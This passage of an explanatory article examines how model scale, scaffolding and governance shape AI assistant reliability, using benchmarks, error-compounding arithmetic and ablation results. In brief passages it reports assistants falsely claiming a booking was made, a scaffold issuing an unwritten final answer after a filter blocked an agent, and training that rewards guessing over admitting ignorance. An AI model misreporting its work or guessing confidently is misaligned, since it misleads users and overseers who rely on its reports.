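# How model scale, scaffolding and governance contribute to the reliability of AI assistants

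## What reliability means, and the three parts of an assistant

An AI assistant is a computer system that takes requests in ordinary language and either answers them or acts on them through other software. It has three parts. The model is a neural network whose parameters, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed once the assistant is in use. The scaffold is conventional software that assembles the text the model receives, carries out the actions the model proposes and determines when the job is over. The governance layer consists of the rules and oversight that limit what the assistant may do, from a permission check in code to a human approver, an auditor or a court. Developers can invest in any of the three, and researchers disagree about which does most to make an assistant do its job correctly every time.

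### One request, followed through

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests assistants on requests such as moving an airline customer's flight from Thursday to Friday. The test uses a simulated customer, a database of 2,000 reservations and a written airline policy. Under that policy, nobody can modify a basic economy flight, and the assistant must list the details of any booking change and get an explicit yes before making it.

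Suppose the ticket is basic economy. The scaffold puts the policy, a list of tools and the customer's message into the model's context, which is the text the model works from. The model issues a call to look up the reservation, and the scaffold runs the call and adds the record to the context. The model should then read the cabin class from the record, decline the change and offer whatever the policy allows, which may be to cancel and book again. If the customer agrees, the model issues the calls, the scaffold runs them and the conversation ends.

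The model can overlook the cabin class, or get the rule right and fill in the wrong flight number. Yao and colleagues read 36 conversations in which GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, failed tasks from the retail half of their test. The model supplied a wrong argument or wrong information in 55% of them, made a wrong decision under the rules in 25%, and handled only part of a compound request in 19%.

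The scaffold can fail even when the model makes no mistakes. It may leave the cabin class out of its summary of a long conversation, or send a booking twice because it lost the airline's first reply. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) cite a benchmark in which naive retries after a lost acknowledgement duplicated the action's external effect in 53% of trials. They also scanned the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the scaffold then issued a final answer that no model had written.

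Governance in the τ-bench airline is incomplete. The booking software rejects a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but it does not enforce the basic economy rule. According to the policy, "The API does not check these for the agent" (an API is the interface through which one program calls another). A single mistake by the model can therefore cause a forbidden change in the database. A few lines of code that check the cabin class would prevent this.

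### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of tasks an assistant gets right, but reliability requires more. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual engineering definition of reliability as the probability that a system will do its intended job without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. To calculate that probability, an engineer needs to know what counts as a failure, what mix of demands the system will face and which conditions the figure applies to.

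None of these is easy to define for an assistant. Failure, for example, can't be judged only from what the assistant says. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an assistant may tell the customer "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation, so a grader should check the database. But that check would pass a booking that the assistant made without asking the customer first. A test can also wrongly fail an assistant. Anthropic describes its model Claude Opus 4.5 failing one because it found a loophole in an airline policy that served the customer better. As for conditions, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence of reliability holds only for the exact configuration that produced it. If the model, a prompt or a tool changes, someone has to retest whatever the change affects. They would also count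 it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the classical formula does not transfer yet, and they propose measuring behaviour instead. Reliability in this working sense is how consistently, robustly and predictably an assistant does its task, and how limited the harm is when it fails. Capability is what the system can do on average or at its best. The two can diverge, and the group's measurements suggest they have.

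### One attempt, any attempt, every attempt

The gap is easiest to see when the same request is made more than once. Pass@1, or accuracy, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the chance that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k.

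| Success per attempt | At least one of 5 | All 5 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 99.9% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | over 99.999% | 95% | 82% |

An assistant that is right 90% of the time will handle five identical requests without a mistake only 59% of the time. The right measure depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. A programmer with a good set of tests can run five attempts and keep the one that works, so pass@5 is the relevant figure. An airline can't discard its failed attempts, because each one affects a customer.

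Real benchmarks average accuracy over many tasks, and raising that average to the power k understates pass^k whenever tasks differ in difficulty. For example, two assistants can both average 90% accuracy. If one always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, its pass^5 is 90%. If the other has a 90% chance of success on every task, its pass^5 is 59%. The first is much easier to work with, because its owner can find the tasks it fails and send them elsewhere. GPT-4o averaged about 61% on the retail tasks of τ-bench. The eighth power of that is 2%, but the measured pass^8 was just under 25%.

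This is typical. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a count of repeated runs by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. All of a model's runs on a task agreed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Evaluators therefore estimate pass^k task by task. If c of n runs of a task succeeded, the unbiased estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. Six successes in eight runs give a pass^3 of 20/56, or 36%, whereas cubing the 75% success rate gives 42%.

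On a sizeable share of tasks, an assistant's success varies from run to run. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, gave GLM-5.3-Flash three attempts at each of 48 tasks. The model got 31% of the tasks right every time and 54% right at least once, so on 23% it succeeded in only one or two of the three attempts.

### How errors compound

The same arithmetic applies inside a single task. Suppose a task has N steps, every step must be right, each is right with probability p independently of the others, and nobody corrects mistakes. The chance of completing the task is then p^N. At 99% per step, that chance falls below one half at 69 steps and is 37% at 100. An assistant would need about 99.9% per step to complete a 100-step task nine times in ten.

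Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) turned this into a model of how success falls with task length. If the risk of fatal error is constant for every minute of work (measured by how long a human would take), success decays exponentially, and each assistant has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In this model, an assistant succeeds 80% of the time on tasks only about a third that long.

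Both assumptions behind p^N often fail, and they fail in opposite directions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a self-conditioning effect, in which errors already present in a model's output make further errors more likely. A step also gets harder when it is part of a longer task. Zhao gave two open models a chain of simple steps, then a chain twice as long that began with the same steps. In all four experiments, accuracy on the shared steps was lower in the longer chain, and the largest part of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt. Accuracy on a short task may therefore overstate how accurately a model will carry out the same steps within a longer one.

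Recovering from errors makes long runs more reliable. Wang, Wen and colleagues use a simple model in which a run can be clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond rescue. Each step has a 3% chance of contaminating a clean run, and each step in a contaminated run has a 5% chance of ruining it for good. With no recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the assistant has a 25% chance per step of catching and undoing the error, about 60% survive. These parameters are illustrative, but they show how much reliability depends on detecting errors. Actual recovery rates vary. *ReflectPO* (2026) found explicit errors in 96% of the runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the successor to τ-bench, and reported a recovery rate of only about 19% for erroneous steps.

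Researchers still disagree about how the risk of failure changes during a task. Ord no longer assumes a constant rate, and argues in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk falls as work proceeds. Zhao objects that the curves cannot show this. If the risk were constant within each task but differed between tasks, the pooled curve would still flatten in the way Ord describes, because successes on long tasks would come mostly from the tasks that suit the assistant. The formula p^N is best treated as a baseline that shows why small error rates matter, since it forecasts particular systems poorly.

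### Four dimensions from safety engineering

In aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, reliability means more than repeated success. Rabanser and colleagues reviewed practice in those fields and found four concerns that recur under different names.

Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions. An assistant might handle the same refund request five times under the same policy, approving it three times and refusing it twice. Rabanser and colleagues score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so this assistant gets 0.04 out of 1. An assistant that failed all five times would get 1, because the score is meant to be separate from accuracy. They apply the same idea to the order of actions and to cost, since an assistant that uses 1,000 tokens (word fragments) on one run and 50,000 on the next is hard to budget for.

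Robustness means staying accurate when conditions change in ways that should not matter. An assistant that books the right flight for "Friday morning" but the wrong one for "Friday AM" is not robust. The measure is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by accuracy under the original ones. The changes include rewording, failed tools and reformatted data.

Predictability is whether people can tell in advance when the assistant will be wrong. If a code-reviewing assistant is right only 55% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, a team that relies on it to block changes will block many good ones. An assistant that reported 70% confidence in every answer would be little better, even if it were right 70% of the time, because the number would not help anyone decide which answers to check.

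Safety, in the narrow sense used here, refers to how severe an assistant's failures are. Two file-management assistants might each complete 80% of their tasks, but one occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder while the other permanently deletes shared documents. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. They keep it out of their overall reliability score because an average would obscure one catastrophic run among 99 harmless ones.

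### What exactly a scaffold is

Research papers mostly call the scaffold a "harness" and the running combination of model and scaffold an "agent". The most exact definition comes from Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of assistants on medical tasks. A scaffold h is three procedures: C builds the context, U executes the action and updates the state, and T decides when to stop. Given a model m and a task, the scaffold starts from the task's initial state and repeats the following until T calls a halt:

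$$\text{context} = C(s), \quad \text{action} \sim m(\text{context}), \quad (\text{observation}, s') \sim U(s, \text{action})$$

Here s is the state, which is everything recorded so far: the conversation, the files, any plan, the database and the remaining budget. C produces the context from this state. The model contributes only the middle term, drawing an action from its distribution of possible responses to that context (∼ means "drawn from"). U then carries out the action, collects the observation and produces the next state, s′. In the airline case, C selects the policy text and the messages to show, U runs the reservation lookup and files the result, and T ends the episode once the customer has an answer.

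The model never has the state itself, only the part that the scaffold exposes, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. If C leaves out the cabin class, a better model will not have it either, unless it calls the lookup again. A benchmark score therefore belongs to a pair (m, h), and attributing it to the model alone requires further evidence.

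### Where the boundaries lie

A system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the conversation, is part of the scaffold. C puts it there, and an operator can rewrite it in a minute without retraining anything, even though it can feel like part of the model's character. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, likewise classifies system instructions under the scaffold's context manager. A prompt is still scaffold when it contains rules. An airline's policy is governance in its role as the company's binding rule, but the copy in the prompt is text that the model may or may not follow. When Yao and colleagues deleted that copy, GPT-4o's success on airline tasks fell by 22 points, from 33% to 11%, while that of the weaker GPT-3.5 fell by about one point, from 11% to 10%. An effect like this, which depends on both the scaffold and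 the model, is called an interaction.

Permission gates are more contentious. A gate is a check that blocks an action, such as a refund above $500, until some condition holds. Programmers often write gates into the scaffold, inside the procedure U, and many authors classify them as part of it. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) makes control mechanisms one of four necessary conditions for a harness, and *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) counts safety permissions and sandboxing as harness engineering. This classification suits an engineer who has to ship all of it, but it is a poor fit for the question of how much outside control contributes, because it would credit every gate's effect to the scaffold.

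Purpose separates scaffolding from governance better than location does. A retry rule is there to get the task done, while a gate enforces an invariant, a rule that must hold on every run, even if the task fails as a result. A gate is therefore governance wherever its code is, provided the model cannot bypass it. Pan and colleagues ask for "independent policy gates that the agent cannot waive", and a line in the prompt asking the model to be careful with refunds would not qualify.

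Inference-time compute, the computation an assistant uses on a task after training has ended, is also divided between model and scaffold. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They learned to do this in training and the ability is stored in their parameters, so it belongs to the model, even though it uses computation each time. Software that calls the model five times and takes a majority vote is part of the scaffold. So is a cap on how much the model may write, which *MedicalHarness* assigns to the harness along with retry and stopping rules.

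### Size, compute and capability

People also use "scale" to mean several different quantities. Parameter count is the number of learned values in the network. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to learn them, which a common rule of thumb estimates at six operations per parameter for every token of training text. By that rule, training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes the same compute as training one with 120 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens.

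Even parameter count is ambiguous in models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. *MedicalHarness* includes two such models, Gemma4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose names give the total and then the active parameters in billions. Qwen has more parameters in total but uses fewer for each token. Neither number measures capability, which also depends on data quality and post-training, and which can be observed only by testing the model with some scaffold. A finding that "bigger models are more reliable" may therefore reflect parameter count, compute, or the many other ways in which newer models are better.

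## The case that reliability comes from the model itself

Many people who build AI models expect assistants to become reliable mainly through better models. In their view, a better model makes fewer mistakes at each step and recovers from a larger share of the mistakes it does make. It also learns in training to do things that engineers once had to build into the scaffold, such as planning a task or checking the result.

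Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, said in a podcast interview that scaffolding can improve performance by "maybe 10-20%", but that "the gain is wiped out with the next model" (transcribed in Versolexis' *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*). Developers can keep rebuilding the scaffold or wait for the next model to bring the same improvement. Claude Code users keep standing instructions for the model in a file called CLAUDE.md. When the file grows too long, Cherny advises them to delete it and restore only the instructions the model turns out to need, and he expects each new model to need fewer. Claude Code also used to list every file the model read, because the model often read the wrong ones and users had to catch the mistake. The team later cut the list to a one-line summary because the model was by then "on the right track almost every time".

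The 10–20% figure is an offhand estimate by Cherny, whose employer sells the models. His team still maintains a shared instruction file of perhaps a couple of thousand tokens and adds to it several times a week.

Leading figures at OpenAI hold similar views. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models are "going to go to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). In *RL for LLMs* (2026), a Stanford lecture, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed AI's progress since 2019 primarily to "scaling data and compute". Brown also expects more capable models to eventually replace harnesses, according to Web Directions' *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a summary of a 2025 interview.

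The argument draws on Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay on 70 years of AI research. Sutton concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who assume a fixed amount of computation can improve a system mainly by building in human knowledge of the problem. This helps for a while, but within a few years far more computation is available, and general methods that can use it outperform systems built that way. Many scaffolds contain such human knowledge. For example, a fixed routine of planning, searching, writing and testing follows an engineer's idea of how to do a job, and it may hold back a model that has learned a better way.

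The lesson doesn't count against every scaffold, because software that runs a model many times and keeps the answer that passes the tests is also a general way of using more computation. Sutton was also writing about which methods win in the long run, whereas an airline deploying an assistant now has to make the current model work.

### From scaling laws to task length

Confidence in better models rests partly on scaling laws. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls predictably as its parameters, training data and compute increase. The Chinchilla study of 2022 worked out how to divide a given amount of compute between parameters and training text. These relationships are power laws, so each further improvement takes more resources than the last. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* gives the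 example of Llama 3.1, a family of open models from Meta. Going from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters raised training compute from 7.0 million to 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. The larger model scored only 2.6 points higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 1.7 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

But 1.7 points can be a large improvement when accuracy is already high. If a model goes from 95% to 96.7%, it has eliminated a third of its errors, and on long tasks this makes a big difference. If errors compound uncorrected, a model with accuracy p per step completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a target success rate s and solving for H gives the longest task the model can do at that rate:

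$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses this formula to argue that small gains on short tests hide large gains in the length of task a model can finish. If accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, the length of task a model can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles this length.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
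|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

Each tenfold cut in errors multiplies every column by ten, which supports the view that better models will bring reliability. But long tasks would still require much lower error rates, since a model that finishes 693-step tasks half the time can manage only about 10 steps if its operator needs 99 successes in 100.

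METR has found that the length of software task that leading models complete half the time doubled about every seven months. By the formula, each doubling requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the last. A model needs 99.31% accuracy per step to complete 100 steps half the time, 99.65% for 200 steps and 99.83% for 400. A benchmark of single steps would therefore show almost no progress while the feasible task length kept doubling.

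### How size and reasoning affect long execution

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al.) also tested directly how well models carry out long tasks, because real models do not meet the formula's assumptions. Each model received a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge or plan of its own, so any failure was a failure to carry out simple instructions.

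The researchers tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 4 to 27 billion. They told the models to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would have done the same.

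Larger models lasted considerably longer. This is some of the best evidence that size itself improves reliability, because it compares models of the same family on a task the smaller ones could also do. The researchers suggest that larger models may contain redundant circuits that compensate for one another's errors. Taking a majority vote over several outputs did not reproduce the gains from size, though it might be expected to if this explanation is right. The researchers had at most four sizes in a family, too few to fit a scaling law.

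The researchers then examined why accuracy fell as the task went on. Two possible causes were the growing length of the context and self-conditioning, the tendency to make more errors after seeing earlier ones. To separate the two, they replaced the model's previous answers with answers of their own, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. When the history was entirely correct, larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect, so size largely solved the problem of context length over 100 turns. But even the largest models performed worse as the share of errors in the history rose, which means size did not solve self-conditioning.

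Self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors, disappeared in Qwen3 models trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. These models were as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. The training may have shifted them from producing likely continuations of the text toward producing correct answers. But the setup also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models worked out each answer afresh, and this scaffolding may explain part of the result. In models that did not reason, removing earlier history from the context also reduced self-conditioning, while asking them to check their own answers helped only partly.

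In a final experiment, the researchers gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without writing out any reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, could not get past six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, Gemini's result would correspond to 99.81% accuracy per word and GPT-5's to 99.99%, so a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point would let GPT-5 handle a list about 18 times as long.

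Reasoning probably works only if the underlying model is good enough. In the Latent Space interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown said that adding reasoning to GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, would have achieved almost nothing. He compared it to asking a pigeon to think very hard about chess. The interviewers note that nobody has tested this directly.

It is less clear how far these results apply to deployed assistants. A few lines of code can add up a list of numbers without error, so a scaffold with a calculator would remove the difficulty. Real tasks also offer more possible actions and more chances to notice a mistake and undo it. Sinha and colleagues accept that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. But they also found self-conditioning on more realistic tests, including WebShop, a simulated online shop.

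### Replacing the model and keeping the scaffold

Another way to measure the model's contribution is to put a new model into an unchanged scaffold. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o tripled the success rate on the airline tasks of τ-bench. But almost all of GPT-4o's advantage disappeared when Yao and colleagues removed the airline's policy from the prompt, so the gain didn't come from the model alone. The result is still consistent with the case for the model, because GPT-3.5 got almost no benefit from the same policy.

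Upgrades of this kind also can't isolate the effect of scale, because newer models differ from older ones in more than size. To measure the effect of parameter count, researchers need models in which size and quality don't rise together as they usually do.

### Small models that reason like large ones

*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that breaks this pattern. A team at the Chinese company Sina Weibo trained an open model with 3 billion parameters on worked solutions from stronger models. They sampled several solutions to each problem so that the small model would learn a range of approaches. They then used reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and science whose answers software could check. They gave most weight to problems the model solved about half the time, because it had little to learn from those it always or never solved.

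The result matches models more than 200 times its size on some tests and falls well short on others:

| Test (scores in %) | VibeThinker-3B | DeepSeek V3.2 (671B) | Kimi K2.5 (1,000B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 94.3 | 94.2 | 93.3 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 76.4 | 78.3 | 81.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 80.2 | 80.8 | 85.0 |
| OJBench (programming contests) | 38.6 | 48.4 | 54.7 |
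| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 70.2 | 82.4 | 87.6 |

Xu and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing two kinds of ability. Reasoning toward a checkable answer relies on a small set of reusable skills, such as searching, applying constraints and correcting errors, which fit into few parameters. Broad knowledge consists of many separate facts and needs enough parameters to store them all. The low score on GPQA-Diamond, which requires a lot of scientific knowledge, fits this account. The OJBench result fits less well, because the small model is still 10 to 16 points behind even though programs are easy to check and contest problems require little factual knowledge. Size may therefore help with the hardest reasoning as well as with facts.

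The small model also depended on stronger ones for training. *Does Reasoning Require Scale?* (2026), an essay that argues for small models, concedes the point: "You can't distill what the teacher doesn't know." Distillation here means training one model on another's outputs. Small models may therefore make good reasoning cheap to run, but someone may still have to build a large model first.

Most of these scores are averages over repeated attempts, so they measure accuracy and reveal little about consistency. The results on LeetCode, a website that runs programming contests, are more informative. The team gave the model four attempts at each of 32 recent contest problems. It passed 123 of the 128 attempts, a higher share than the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. Four of its five failures came in a single contest, in which seven other models also passed exactly 12 of 16 attempts. This suggests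 that the model failed one hard problem every time and rarely failed problems it could solve.

*Does Reasoning Require Scale?* raises the separate concern that small models "just have no idea when they're wrong", but offers no measurements of this. If this is true, a small model would need some outside check to decide which of its answers to pass to a larger one.

VibeThinker-3B is an extreme case of a general trend toward getting the same performance from fewer parameters. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) introduced capability density, which is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's performance, divided by the number the given model has. A model with 5 billion parameters that performs like a 10-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. The researchers fitted the trend to 29 open base models and found that the highest density doubled about every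 3.3 months, as *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) recounts. At that rate, a model would need only about a twelfth of the parameters to match the best model of a year before. The measure is limited by the quality of the benchmarks it uses, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability.

### Facts still take up space

The densing law does not appear to hold for factual knowledge. A model can work out the answer to an equation, but not the year in which an obscure museum opened. Even if it can narrow the date to the last 500 years, it must have stored about 9 bits of information to pick the right year. In experiments, language models could store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

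*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge better than the number in use. This makes sense if facts are spread across the whole network.

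Li then checked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. If density doubled every 3.5 months for facts too, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Reasoning before answering raised accuracy by only 2.3 points on average in 30 pairs of models, and the benefit disappeared on the most obscure questions. Brown made the same point, saying "you either know it or you don't" about someone's date of birth when you can't search the web.

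The link with size is probably somewhat weaker than these numbers imply. Li graded the questions with six models of increasing capability and discarded about 15% because a weaker model had succeeded where a stronger one had failed. The first five models were also in order of size, so this filter tends to keep questions on which size helps. The score also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, which lowers the results of cautious models. Claude Opus fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, and Li attributes the drop mostly to more frequent refusals. Still, these problems probably could not hide a gain of more than a point a month.

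How much knowledge an assistant must store depends on what it can look up. The τ-bench assistant gets the cabin class from a database and the rules from its prompt, so it needs few facts of its own. A small model is a poor choice for answering medical or legal questions from memory, however well it reasons, because that requires many stored facts.

### Knowing more and guessing less

A model that lacks a fact can still be reliable if it declines to answer. Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods that a model produces when it guesses instead. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* measures knowledge and guessing separately, using 6,000 questions from business, law, health and other fields. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining or answering in part.

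The two measures rank models very differently. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's largest and most capable models, had the highest accuracy, at 67%. MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model that can answer few questions can still have a low hallucination rate if it declines nearly all the others. The test's overall index combines the two measures by rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 24% of the questions wrongly. It would therefore have given a wrong answer, instead of declining, on nearly three quarters of the questions it didn't get right.

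Comparisons among open models support the same conclusion. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that larger models tended to have more factual knowledge, but that Llama 3.1 405B scored higher on the index than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it hallucinated less. Llama's hallucination rate of 51% was among the lowest at the time.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces models' false statements to how developers train and grade them. The first stage of training, pretraining, teaches a model to reproduce the distribution of text in its training data. In principle, such a model could also sort true statements from false ones, if we count a statement as true when the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that sorts badly must give substantial probability to falsehoods, so it will sometimes produce them. Kalai and colleagues prove that its rate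 of false output is at least about twice its rate of sorting errors, apart from correction terms that are small in cases such as birthdays, where there are 364 wrong dates for every right one.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't memorised. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. This holds for a model of any size, even if the training data contain no errors. A model could avoid hallucinating by answering "I don't know" to everything, but then it would fail at predicting text, which is what pretraining trains it to do.

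Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues compare a Model A that admits when it is unsure with a Model B that has the same knowledge but guesses whenever it is unsure. Suppose each can correctly answer 60 questions out of 100 without guessing, and one guess in ten is right. Model A scores 60 and Model B scores 64, so a developer who trains for the higher score will end up with Model B, which gives 36 false answers. If benchmarks deducted a point for each wrong answer, Model A would still score 60, but Model B would score only 28. Guessing would then raise the expected score only when the guess was more likely to be right than wrong.

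The researchers don't think adding more hallucination tests would be enough, because the many benchmarks that reward guessing would outweigh them. They want the main benchmarks to stop penalising models for expressing uncertainty. That would improve the model, as Cherny and Brown would expect, but the improvement would come from a change in grading and would not require more parameters.

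## The case that the reasoning environment matters more than size

Developers who can't retrain a model can still rebuild its scaffold, the software around it, and some researchers think this is often the better investment on long tasks. Zhang and colleagues present the most careful version of this argument, the binding constraint thesis, in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They hold that on long tasks, the scaffold often affects performance more than the choice among frontier models of comparable capability. In those cases the scaffold is the binding constraint, the part developers have to improve before other changes will help much.

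### The binding constraint argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every benchmark score belongs to a model and a scaffold together.
2. The model sees only what the scaffold puts in its context, so it can learn that an action failed only if the scaffold reports the failure.
3. On a long task, something usually goes wrong. A tool call times out, an edit fails, or an important fact drops out of the context.
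4. A better model makes such failures rarer, but what happens after one depends on the scaffold.
5. Models of similar capability fail at similar rates. Their results therefore differ less than those of a scaffold that handles failures well and one that handles them badly.

To make the claim testable, Zhang and colleagues write B(M, H) for the score of model M in scaffold H, and compare two variances:

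$$HV(M) = \mathrm{Var}_H[B(M,H)], \qquad MV(H) = \mathrm{Var}_M[B(M,H)]$$

HV measures how much one model's score varies across scaffolds, and MV measures how much scores vary across models in one scaffold. According to the thesis, HV is often at least as large as MV. A larger average MV in an experiment on long tasks with comparable models would refute the thesis. Zhang and colleagues ran such an experiment on coding tasks, with three models and three scaffolds, and found that HV was much larger.

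They use three ideas from control theory to explain why. A run is stable if its expected distance from the goal does not grow from one step to the next. Context drift is how far the context has moved from the original task. Control lag is the number of steps between the scaffold detecting a problem and the model receiving a corrective signal. For example, if a booking fails at step 12 and the model receives the signal at step 15, the model acts for three steps as if the booking had succeeded. The experiment did not measure any of these quantities, so they make the thesis plausible but are not yet evidence for it.

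The claim that recovery belongs to the scaffold is the most doubtful part of the argument. Zhang and colleagues write that the response to a failure "does not improve when the model is upgraded". But a scaffold can only deliver an error message, and the model still has to interpret it and choose a better action. Training can improve this ability, as it did for the Qwen3 reasoning models that stayed accurate despite earlier errors. The thesis's experiment also suggests that recovery depends on both the scaffold and the model. Moving from the simplest scaffold to the fullest raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points, but raised those of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 by only 8.5. This objection does not affect the weaker claim that no model can respond to a failure the scaffold never reports.

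### Two conditions that popular versions drop

The thesis applies only when the task is long and the models are of similar strength. If a model answers a question in one step, there is no history to manage and no failed action to recover from, so the scaffold makes little difference. And if one model is far stronger than another, the difference can outweigh the effect of any scaffold. The jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o on τ-bench is therefore consistent with the thesis.

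Zhang and colleagues picked three models that had scored 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6 on a coding leaderboard, then ran them in scaffolds that ranged from minimal to elaborate. Because the models were nearly equal, the choice of model could make little difference. This is fair, because the thesis is about comparable models, but the result doesn't help anyone choose between a weak model and a strong one. They also concede that nobody has a clean test of whether two models are comparable, since leaderboard scores depend on scaffolds.

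These limits are easy to overlook. Zhang and colleagues themselves conclude that "reliability over a horizon is a controller property", where the controller is the scaffold. A study of how well assistants follow banking rules is titled *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), although one of its four models performed about equally well in every scaffold. *Mingbird* (2026) is more careful, noting that the thesis concerns long tasks and frontier models and treating small models that run on a personal computer as a separate question.

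### Switching off one mechanism at a time

Whole scaffolds differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show which parts matter. For their *MedicalHarness* study, Wang and colleagues therefore built MH-Lab, a plain scaffold with three mechanisms that they could switch off separately:

- **Context management:** the model summarises older history when the context is nearly full.
- **Planning:** the model can record a plan, which the scaffold then shows it on every turn.
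- **Direct tool exposure:** the context lists every tool and how to call it. With this off, the model has to search for a tool and then call it through a separate command.

Two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B, each attempted 107 medical tasks three times. Some tasks involved calculating risk scores from a patient's record, and others involved finding one fact in a history of 70 to 100 consultations. The rest were data work, such as screening patients for clinical trials, or browser work, such as resolving a denied insurance claim. Task scores run from 0 to 1, and an asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval excludes zero.

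| | Calculation | Retrieval | Data work | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, full scaffold** | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| without context management | +0.01 | −0.12* | −0.04 | −0.39* |
| without planning | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
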